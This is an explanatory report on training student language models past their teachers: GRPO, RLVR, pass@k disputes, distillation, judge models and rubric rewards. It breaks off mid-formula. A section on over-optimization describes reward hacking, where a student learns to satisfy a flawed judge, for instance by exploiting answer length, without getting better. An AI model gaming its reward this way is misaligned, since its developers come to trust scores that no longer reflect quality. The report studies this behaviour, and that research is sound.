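Suppose the student tries the remainder problem eight times and gets 49 twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx1.73$, and each wrong answer has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones, in proportion to each answer's advantage.

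| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer in a group of eight has a large effect on the student's training. But if all eight are wrong, none is better than average, and the student learns nothing from them. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all eight wrong 92% of the time, so it usually learns nothing from that problem.

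An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well the student will do, and uses that prediction in place of the group average. GRPO saves the memory and computation this takes. Like PPO, it limits how far one update can go. If $u$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the student wrote the answer, then the token contributes

$$\min\big(u\,A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(u,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

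to the quantity that training maximises. The clip function keeps $u$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a right answer from 50% to 60% helps, but raising it further earns nothing until the student has written new answers. GRPO can also add a KL penalty that holds the student near an earlier version of itself, although some developers leave it out.

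Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if a single line decided the result. If the student does nine lines of arithmetic correctly and makes a mistake in the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely. These misassigned penalties average out only over many answers, because correct lines appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

The student also does better if it keeps writing new answers as it improves. DeepSeek's researchers compared rejection sampling from the original model with rejection sampling from the current version of the student. The two did about equally well early in training, but sampling from the current version was clearly better later, when the student's answers had become quite different from the original model's.

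### A program that outplayed the games it could have copied

Go programs are a clear example of learners surpassing the examples available to them, because the rules determine the winner of every game with very little computation. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

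*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) also reports on a network of the same design trained on human games. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of starting training. Closer imitation of the players did not mean stronger play, and the same distinction applies to the student with 90% accuracy.

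Go is easier to learn this way than mathematics, because a program that plays against itself has an opponent of its own strength. It wins about half of its games however badly it plays, so it always has both wins and losses to learn from, whereas a competition problem does not become easier for a weak student. AlphaGo Zero also searched many moves ahead before each turn, so its network could learn from better moves than its own first choices.

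### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

To test how far a language model could get without worked examples, DeepSeek took a pre-trained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, received a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, as described in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company says this training taught the model strategies such as checking its own work.

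DeepSeek's 2025 Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1, the version DeepSeek released as its main product, also trained on worked examples and had further stages of human-supervised training. It scored 79.8%, about two points more than R1-Zero achieved without copied reasoning.

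R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason through long problems without a stronger model's worked solutions, though its pre-training text contained a great deal of human mathematics and probably some writing by other AI models. It had no teacher, so it isn't evidence that a student can overtake one.

Reinforcement learning did less for other kinds of work. According to a Nature Asia press release, R1 sometimes mixes languages, is sensitive to the wording of prompts, and has not improved markedly on some tasks in fields such as software engineering. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, attributes the weak gains in software engineering to slow evaluation, which kept the researchers from using reinforcement learning extensively there. Software can therefore be checkable in principle but take too long to check to pass Wei's test of speed.

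### New ability or better reliability?

The success of programs like AlphaGo Zero led many people to expect that RLVR would let language models discover new ways of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, challenged this expectation using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

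Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another has a 60% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. The second model scores higher on pass@1, by 30% to 5%, but the first scores higher on pass@256, by nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal throughout their experiments, which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before RLVR than after it. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

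Lucky guesses could inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 256 times would hit the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. They found that guessing explains little of the result, at least on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. There, the untrained model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The AIME sample was much smaller, with valid solutions to five of six problems for the untrained model and four of six for the trained one.

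The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from the stronger R1 had a higher pass@$k$ than its starting model at every value of $k$. If Yue and colleagues are right, copying increases the number of problems a student can solve, while RLVR makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. A student could still beat its teacher at pass@1, which is what most benchmarks measure, without solving anything the teacher couldn't solve in 256 attempts.

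*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) studied two small Qwen models, sorting problems by how often the model had solved them in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On the training set, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solve rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on problems it had solved 65 to 128 times, compared with 0.5 points on problems it had never solved. On the test set, it failed every attempt after RLVR on 16.7% of the problems it had previously solved one to four times. The paper attributes this pattern to the rule that a group of eight wrong answers has no effect on the update. Easier problems then determine how the shared parameters change, and the student can lose its few successes on hard ones.

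Their other experiment fits less well with the idea that RLVR only makes existing answers more frequent. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct answers, as in rejection sampling, raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while using correct answers from its RLVR-trained version raised it to 74.2%, close to the trained version's 74.8%. The trained model's answers were evidently better training examples, even though both sets reached correct results.

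Kim and colleagues also trained a model on a teacher's solutions, but only for questions the student could already sometimes solve. The student's accuracy rose without a meaningful increase in pass@k, whereas DeepSeek's distilled model improved on both. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands ability only when it brings new knowledge. However, DeepSeek reportedly used 800,000 examples, so the amount of data could explain part of the difference.

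Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model beat its starting model over a wide range of $k$, including on tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The starting model had been distilled from R1, so the experiment tested RLVR on a model that had already learned by copying.

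### The replies of 2026

In reply, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute what a fall in pass@256 means in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that a problem the student solves in one of eight attempts is already almost certain to yield a success in 256, so further training on it can't raise pass@256 but still narrows the range of the student's answers. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

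The researchers also tracked problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but the student lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO's advantage is zero when every attempt fails, so the researchers gave each wrong answer a fixed penalty of −1 instead. Making a common mistake less likely leaves more probability for other answers, including right ones.

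The final method, which concentrates on problems the student rarely or never solves, matched or slightly beat the untrained model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. Its only clear win was on AIME 2025, where it scored 63.3% against the untrained model's 53.3%. That gap is three problems out of 30, so the results are stronger evidence that better training can preserve ability than that it adds much.

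No finite number of failed attempts can prove that success was impossible before training. Kim and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. So "new" ability means ability that was previously too rare to find, and researchers who set different limits on the number of attempts will count different amounts of it.

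*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how better reliability can look like a new ability. In an illustrative case, a solution needs 100 steps and the student gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, so it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. A student that has only become better at steps it already knew can thus start solving problems it almost never solved before.

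Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or patterns of activity in the network, that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes what a model outputs without changing how it represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. These findings are compatible, because a model could develop new features for reasoning and still represent arithmetic errors the same way.

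Theory suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the starting model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for controlling the difficulty of the problems as training proceeds. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, that RLVR sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This seems to be the best reading of these experiments.

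Both sides of the dispute agree that RLVR raises accuracy on single attempts, which is all a student needs to beat its teacher on an ordinary benchmark. The dispute matters more for problems that neither the student nor the teacher has ever solved, where extra reliability on easier problems may not be enough.

### Copying and practising on the same problems

*Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, July 2026) compared imitation with RLVR on programming problems. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google solved a shared set of problems, and a program tested their solutions. Kim either fine-tuned the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, on the tested solutions from the Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI models, or trained it on problems with GRPO, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed.

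Before training, the student solved 4 of 68 separate competition problems (5.9%). After imitation it solved 2 (2.9%), while under RLVR it solved 6 (8.8%) at its best and 5 (7.4%) by the end of training. With so few successes, a difference of two problems could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence that RLVR works better.

The evidence that imitation does harm is somewhat stronger. On 150 simpler problems, the student's score fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, depending on which of three teachers it imitated. A 32-billion-parameter student also got worse with each teacher. These six results aren't fully independent, because all the students were tested on the same problems.

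Even at its best, the student was far from overtaking its teachers, which solved 50–77% of a different set of hard competition problems. Kim argues that teachers are most valuable when they jointly build problems for the student to practise on. But the study's main RLVR result used public competition problems with existing tests, so it provides little evidence about what the teachers added.

### Letting the checker decide when to copy

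A developer can train a model with both a teacher and a checker. The checker shows whether an answer is right but not which step decided it. The teacher can rate every token, but it may rate a wrong answer above a right one. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, the student copies the teacher only when the teacher's ratings agree with the checker's verdict.

The student writes several answers, and the checker's scores determine each answer's advantage, as in GRPO. The method then compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the whole answer.

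| Student's answer | Teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does | Teacher gives it a lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above average for its group | Copy the teacher | Ignore the teacher |
| Average or below | Ignore the teacher | Copy the teacher |

Suppose the student solves the remainder problem by listing powers of 7, but the teacher gives that method a low probability and a theorem a much higher one. Ordinary on-policy distillation would train the student away from a method that works, while the gate lets the student keep it. If the student instead answers 43 and the teacher gives that answer a higher probability than the student does, the gate stops the student from learning the teacher's mistake.

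The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 14-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. When long answers were allowed, the student averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks before training, 50.9% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 53.7% with the gate. On MATH, the corresponding scores were 41.1%, 49.8% and 52.6%. The teacher scored 76.1%, so the student did not come close to overtaking it. The gated student also became worse at following instructions, with its score on a test of that skill falling from 52.2% before training to 48.7%.

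The gate alone doesn't remove the teacher ceiling. It stops the teacher from erasing some of the student's good habits, but the remaining updates still pull the student toward the teacher, and no separate reward pushes it beyond the teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the checker to set the direction of every update, and the teacher only determines which tokens in a successful answer get most of the credit.

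For each token, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's, then rescales these ratios so that their geometric mean over the answer is 1. If the ratios in a three-token answer are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, their geometric mean is 0.5, so the weights become 2, 1 and 0.5. If the answer was above average, the first token gets four times as much credit as the last. For wrong answers, all the weights are 1, because otherwise the tokens the teacher preferred would get the largest penalties and the student would learn to avoid them.

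Wang and colleagues compared this with other methods on ten mathematics benchmarks, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher already trained with GRPO. The table gives the students' average accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 1.7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.0 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| Both, with their losses added together | 56.4 | 44.9 |
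| Distilled reinforcement learning | 59.0 | 46.4 |

On-policy distillation improved students quickly but soon levelled off, while GRPO improved them more slowly but for longer. Distillation worked slightly better for the smaller student and GRPO for the larger one, as one would expect if a teacher helps most when the student is well below it. Adding the two losses together gave no clear gain over GRPO alone, probably because imitation held the student back. When the teacher's preferences also affected wrong answers, the larger student's average fell from 59.0% to 50.2%.

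### What practitioners say copied data is for

People who train models commercially or publish open ones describe similar roles for distillation and reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge sees distilled data mainly as a way to get training started, and credits the "real capabilities leaps" to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Copied answers are a poor fit during RLVR itself because the student needs to learn from its own attempts. Millidge cites R1-Zero as proof that training can start without distilled data, though less efficiently.

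Lambert, who also treats copied answers as the first stage of a long process, thinks they help most when a developer moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. He rejects the suggestion that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because this would cost too much and using models as graders is messy. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek used Claude in a similar way, but Lambert thinks there were too few samples to have had much effect. He expects distillation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

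Both accounts come from practitioners, and neither includes measurements. Millidge acknowledges that his company distils from other models, so he has some interest in playing down distillation's importance. The experiments also suggest his view needs qualifying. Benchmarks usually give a model one attempt per problem, so its score rises when RLVR makes it reliable, and RLVR gets the credit even if training on copied solutions first enabled the model to solve those problems.

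Millidge thinks getting the first few successes is rarely the main difficulty. He says developers struggle more with building a wide range of practice environments that the student can't exploit, and with handling checkers that make mistakes. A follower can copy a rival's answers to start training, but it has to solve these problems itself.

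## Tasks where the only judge is another model or a person

Essays have no answer key, so a developer training a student to write better ones has to use judgments from people, the teacher or another model as the reward. The fourth premise holds only if none of these judges can make a student better than a strong teacher at a reasonable cost.

### Turning an opinion into a reward

The simplest method is to have a judge model rate each of the student's answers, say 7 out of 10, and use the rating as the reward in reinforcement learning. Comparing two answers is easier than rating one alone, so many developers have the judge score answers in pairs and then average each answer's scores.

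Running a large judge on every answer is expensive, so developers often train a reward model instead. This is a language model that outputs a single number for each answer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The usual assumption is that if answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

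If a reward model gives one essay on the Treaty of Versailles a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1, it predicts that a reader will choose the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards so that the model gives a higher probability to the choices readers actually made. After that, the model can score new essays without readers.

With either method, the student learns to maximise its expected reward, as in RLVR, but the reward comes from an opinion instead of a checker. If the opinion is the teacher's, an essay's true quality affects the reward only through what the teacher thinks of it. This training pulls the student toward the essays its teacher would rate highest, rather than toward those the teacher would write, as copying does.

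The student therefore also learns the teacher's preferences. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research in which model judges recognised and favoured their own writing, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar a text is. A student that has copied its teacher's style may therefore get high ratings partly because its writing resembles the teacher's.

The same review reports that strong model judges agree with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), model judges and people with finance or investment experience preferred the same piece of financial advice 78.7% of the time (50% by chance) and picked the same best market commentary 52.7% of the time (20% by chance). This was a pilot with 15 people, but it suggests that model judges' preferences often match people's even in specialised writing.

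### Is it easier to recognise good work than to produce it?

Many people can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. If the same is true of a teacher model, training a student on its judgments could make the student a better writer than the teacher.

Suppose the teacher writes 16 essays, rates them all and trains the student on the one it rates highest. Each rating is the essay's true quality plus a random error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this situation. If the qualities and errors are normally distributed and we measure everything from its average, then

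$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{rating}]=\text{rating}\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the errors in the teacher's ratings vary as much as the quality of its essays, on average only half of a rating's distance above the mean reflects quality. The highest of 16 ratings will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, so the chosen essay will be about 1.25 above it, better than roughly 89% of the teacher's essays. A student that always wrote this well would have overtaken its teacher, even though its only training signal was the teacher's unreliable ratings.

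In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,000 difficult mathematics problems. The reward was a rating from an unchanged copy of the same model, which had no answer key. The student's average over five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 38.8%, so it outscored the model that had judged it.

This is another counterexample to the premise that a student needs an outside signal to overtake its teacher. But a judge can check a mathematical solution for errors, while there is much less agreement about what counts as an error in an essay. The student can also improve only until it writes the essays its teacher rates highest. If the teacher can't distinguish a subtle argument from one that just sounds confident, its ratings won't teach the student to make subtle arguments.

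### Judges on questions they cannot answer

The objection works only if the teacher can recognise good answers that it wouldn't give itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this by separating the questions a model judge could answer from those it couldn't. The judges agreed with human annotators less often on the questions they couldn't answer.

A judge's average agreement with people can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions and agrees with people on 90% of those, but on only 55% of the rest. Its overall agreement is 83%. But a student overtakes its teacher largely by getting right what the teacher gets wrong, and on those questions this judge's verdicts are little better than chance.

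*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners expected more than 90%. When a model graded the written work, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

A model judges answers better when it has a good reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with people more often than the much stronger GPT-4o when Qwen had better references and GPT-4o had synthetic ones. Information from outside the judge made up for the difference in ability.

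Judges also agree with each other more when they have a reference answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average pairwise agreement among 11 open models rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. This doesn't prove the judges became more accurate, because a mistake in the reference could mislead all of them in the same way. And if a stronger model writes the reference, the student is again learning from a teacher.

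Krumdick and colleagues' result applies most clearly to the facts in an essay. A teacher that dates the signing of the Treaty of Versailles to January 1920, the month it came into force, may mark down an essay that correctly gives June 1919. The result doesn't settle whether the teacher could recognise a better argument than its own.

### When a better score means a worse answer

Training against an imperfect judge can improve a student for a while and then make it worse. Some answers get high ratings because of the judge's mistakes, and the student finds more of them the longer it trains. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is a form of reward hacking, and the risk is higher without a checker because the student can satisfy the judge without reasoning any better, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

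To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, because they needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. This model marked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and recorded how the 6-billion-parameter model scored the results.

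They measured the amount of optimisation as

$$d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised model}\,\|\,\text{original model})},$$

so $d$ is zero at the start and grows as the model's answers become less like the ones it used to give. They found that the true score, meaning the stand-in's, followed one of two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

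The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning, although it breaks down very close to $d=0$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. A larger $\beta$ means that the judge's mistakes cancel the student's gains sooner.

For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ in the first formula, the true score is $d(1-0.25d)$. Its slope, $1-0.5d$, reaches zero at $d=2$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$, so each distance $d$ corresponds to a number of answers $n$.

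| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of six answers already gives three quarters of the possible gain. At $d=4$ the answers are on average no better than the original model's, and beyond that they are worse. The judge's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer looking only at that score would think training was still going well.

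With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the same judge than a smaller one, and both peaked at about the same distance from their starting points. A student near its teacher's level therefore has less to gain from a judge's opinion than a weaker student, and would have to stop at about the same point.

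Random errors like those in the essay example can't explain the fall, because they would only make the true score rise more slowly than the rating. Some of the judge's mistakes must get worse as the student moves away from familiar answers. A judge that slightly prefers longer essays does little harm when all the essays are about the same length, but it could do a lot of harm once the student starts writing ten-page essays.

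*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the student directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. The formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the ground truth. Smaller models were more likely to exploit simple features such as answer length, and correcting for length didn't stop over-optimization.

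More preference data helps, but more and more slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias showed that with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, which is $d^2$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

When $K$ is small, the gain is proportional to $d$, as in Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-$n$ near the start. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the student has learned all it can from the comparisons. By this formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 25%, and going to 30 million raises it by about another 17%.

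Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing how good the answers are, so a developer who keeps collecting new comparisons of the student's latest answers might do better than the theory allows.

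### Training the judge first

One way to delay over-optimization is to train the judge on the kind of answers that the student actually writes. Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with a method called RLLM:

1. The 1.7-billion-parameter student wrote 16 answers to each of a set of difficult mathematics problems.
2. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer as right or wrong. This produced a balanced set of 18,774 examples.
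3. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to give the same verdicts by reinforcement learning, writing out its reasoning before each one.
4. The student trained by reinforcement learning on this judge's ratings.

The table shows the student's average accuracy over the five mathematics competitions. In every row below the first, the student trained on the same difficult problems without answer keys.

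| Source of the reward | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best ready-made reward model | 36.1 |
| Copy of the student | 38.8 |
| Copy of the student, trained as a judge | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 41.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained as a judge | 43.4 |

The student even did better with the trained judge than with an automatic checker. It reached 39.6% when it trained on easier-to-check problems and a program compared its answers with an answer key. The judge read the whole solution, whereas the program looked only at the final answer.

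Most of the improvement came from using a larger judge. Training added only 1.5 points, and it added nothing when the judge was as small as the student. Training the large judge on other models' answers made it slightly less useful than the untrained version. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be clearly more capable than the student. A follower whose student is already close to the best available judge may therefore gain little from this method.

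Training against a fairly accurate judge can also make a model worse. In a separate experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter student on problems whose answers were complicated expressions. The judges were given the correct answers and only had to decide whether the student's were equivalent. One small judge matched human labels on 82.7% of a set of hard cases, and training against it lowered the student's average over several benchmarks from 13.3% to 9.5%. GPT-OSS-120B matched them on 95.2% of the same cases, and training against it raised the average to 31.8%.

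Aggarwal and colleagues used their trained judge only for mathematics. For open-ended chat, they trained the student on 1,000 real user prompts, with an untrained copy of it comparing its answers two at a time. Other models then estimated its win rate, or how often they preferred its answer to a fixed rival's. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval, a general chat test, with an adjustment for length, and GPT-4.1 judged two parts of ArenaHard.

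| Source of the reward | General chat | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Reward model Athene | 38.0% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Reward model Skywork | 43.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Copy of the student | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

The student's creative writing win rate more than doubled without any checker, so a judge's opinion can clearly improve writing. Stronger models also rated the student a better writer than the copy that judged it. But those models may share the small judge's tastes, and the student still lost most comparisons, with a win rate of 14.7%. The experiment shows that a weak model can improve its writing by judging itself, but not that a strong model can overtake the best models this way. Aggarwal and colleagues left training a judge for such tasks to future work.

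### What human preferences add

People judge independently of the teacher, so they can reward a student for writing something the teacher would have underrated. OpenAI provided early evidence in 2020, when it trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model built from people's comparisons of summaries. Readers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones in the training data. Those were mostly quick summaries by the people who wrote the posts, so the standard was not very high, but the models had clearly done more than imitate them.

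Two years later, OpenAI used a similar method for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This is a counterexample to the strictest form of the fourth premise, because a signal for writing exists and has taken models past the examples they learned from.

The premise is more plausible as a claim about cost. Gao and colleagues say they used a stand-in for human judges because human comparisons were expensive. If a careful reader needs ten minutes to read two essays and choose one, 100,000 comparisons would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

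Finding out whether a student has overtaken its teacher also takes many readers. If people prefer the student's essays 52% of the time, a developer needs about 2,500 comparisons before that two-point margin over 50% is twice its standard error. The developer has to repeat the test for each new version of the student.

A model can do most of the judging, with a few human verdicts used to correct its biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it's judging, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. The savings in practice were even smaller. The theorem is about measuring models, but training has a similar problem, because a student that has caught up with its teacher can't learn much from the teacher's verdicts unless people correct them.

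Some followers can get human opinions more cheaply than others. A company with a popular chatbot can record which of two answers its users choose, so Kevin Xu's distinction between independent Chinese labs and those with access to a parent company's products matters here. But users can miss factual errors, as the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT did, so their choices are an imperfect measure of quality. Better raters cost more, and Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that each further improvement requires many more of their ratings.

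### The dispute over Claude as a grader

Followers can also use a rival's model as the judge. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. It said they included "rubric-based grading tasks" that used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading an answer. Other exchanges asked for reasoning or for censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic didn't say how many of the total were for grading.

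Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have mattered much. In Interconnects, he expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4. He also thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader during training, because its access to Claude was spread over so many accounts. In his later article, he called such graders messy and suggested that the data had probably helped to initialise an internal model or run a small training experiment.

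Aggarwal and colleagues' training settings support Lambert's point about scale. They trained a small student for up to 1,000 steps, with eight answers to each prompt and batches of 32. If a batch means 32 prompts, each step needed 256 ratings and the full run up to 256,000. Even if DeepSeek had used all its exchanges for grading, they would have covered fewer than 600 steps of this fairly small experiment.

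Training a judge takes far less data than grading a whole run. Aggarwal and colleagues trained theirs on only 18,774 labelled examples, so a fraction of DeepSeek's exchanges could have been enough to train an in-house judge that then rated millions of answers. This is compatible with Lambert's suggestion about an internal model. The benefit might still have been small, since training the judge added only 1.5 points in the mathematics experiment. Neither Anthropic nor Lambert has published a measurement of how the grades affected DeepSeek's models.

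## Tasks that can be checked in part

Many tasks fall between the remainder problem, which a program can mark, and the essay, which needs a reader's opinion. A developer can check something about an answer to such a task but not everything, and what stays unchecked varies:

- Result without reasoning: a program can confirm that an answer is 49, but not that the steps leading to it are valid.
- Some criteria without the whole: a grader can easily tell whether medical advice names the right dose, but not whether the advice as a whole is sound.
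- Truth after a delay: a forecast of an election has a definite right answer, but nobody knows it until the count.

A reader can look up a research report's citations immediately, but has to use judgment on its argument and may wait years to learn whether its predictions hold. A student model can overtake its teacher on the parts that can be checked, as it can in mathematics. Whether the student then writes better reports overall depends on how training affects the other parts.

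### How rubric training works

For tasks like medical advice, developers can ask a judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions, with reference answers.
2. A stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read each question and its reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average.
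3. That model also labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a likely mistake, and an answer earns the points by avoiding it.
4. The student wrote 16 answers to each question.
5. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each answer met.
6. GRPO trained the student on the resulting rewards.

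The reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

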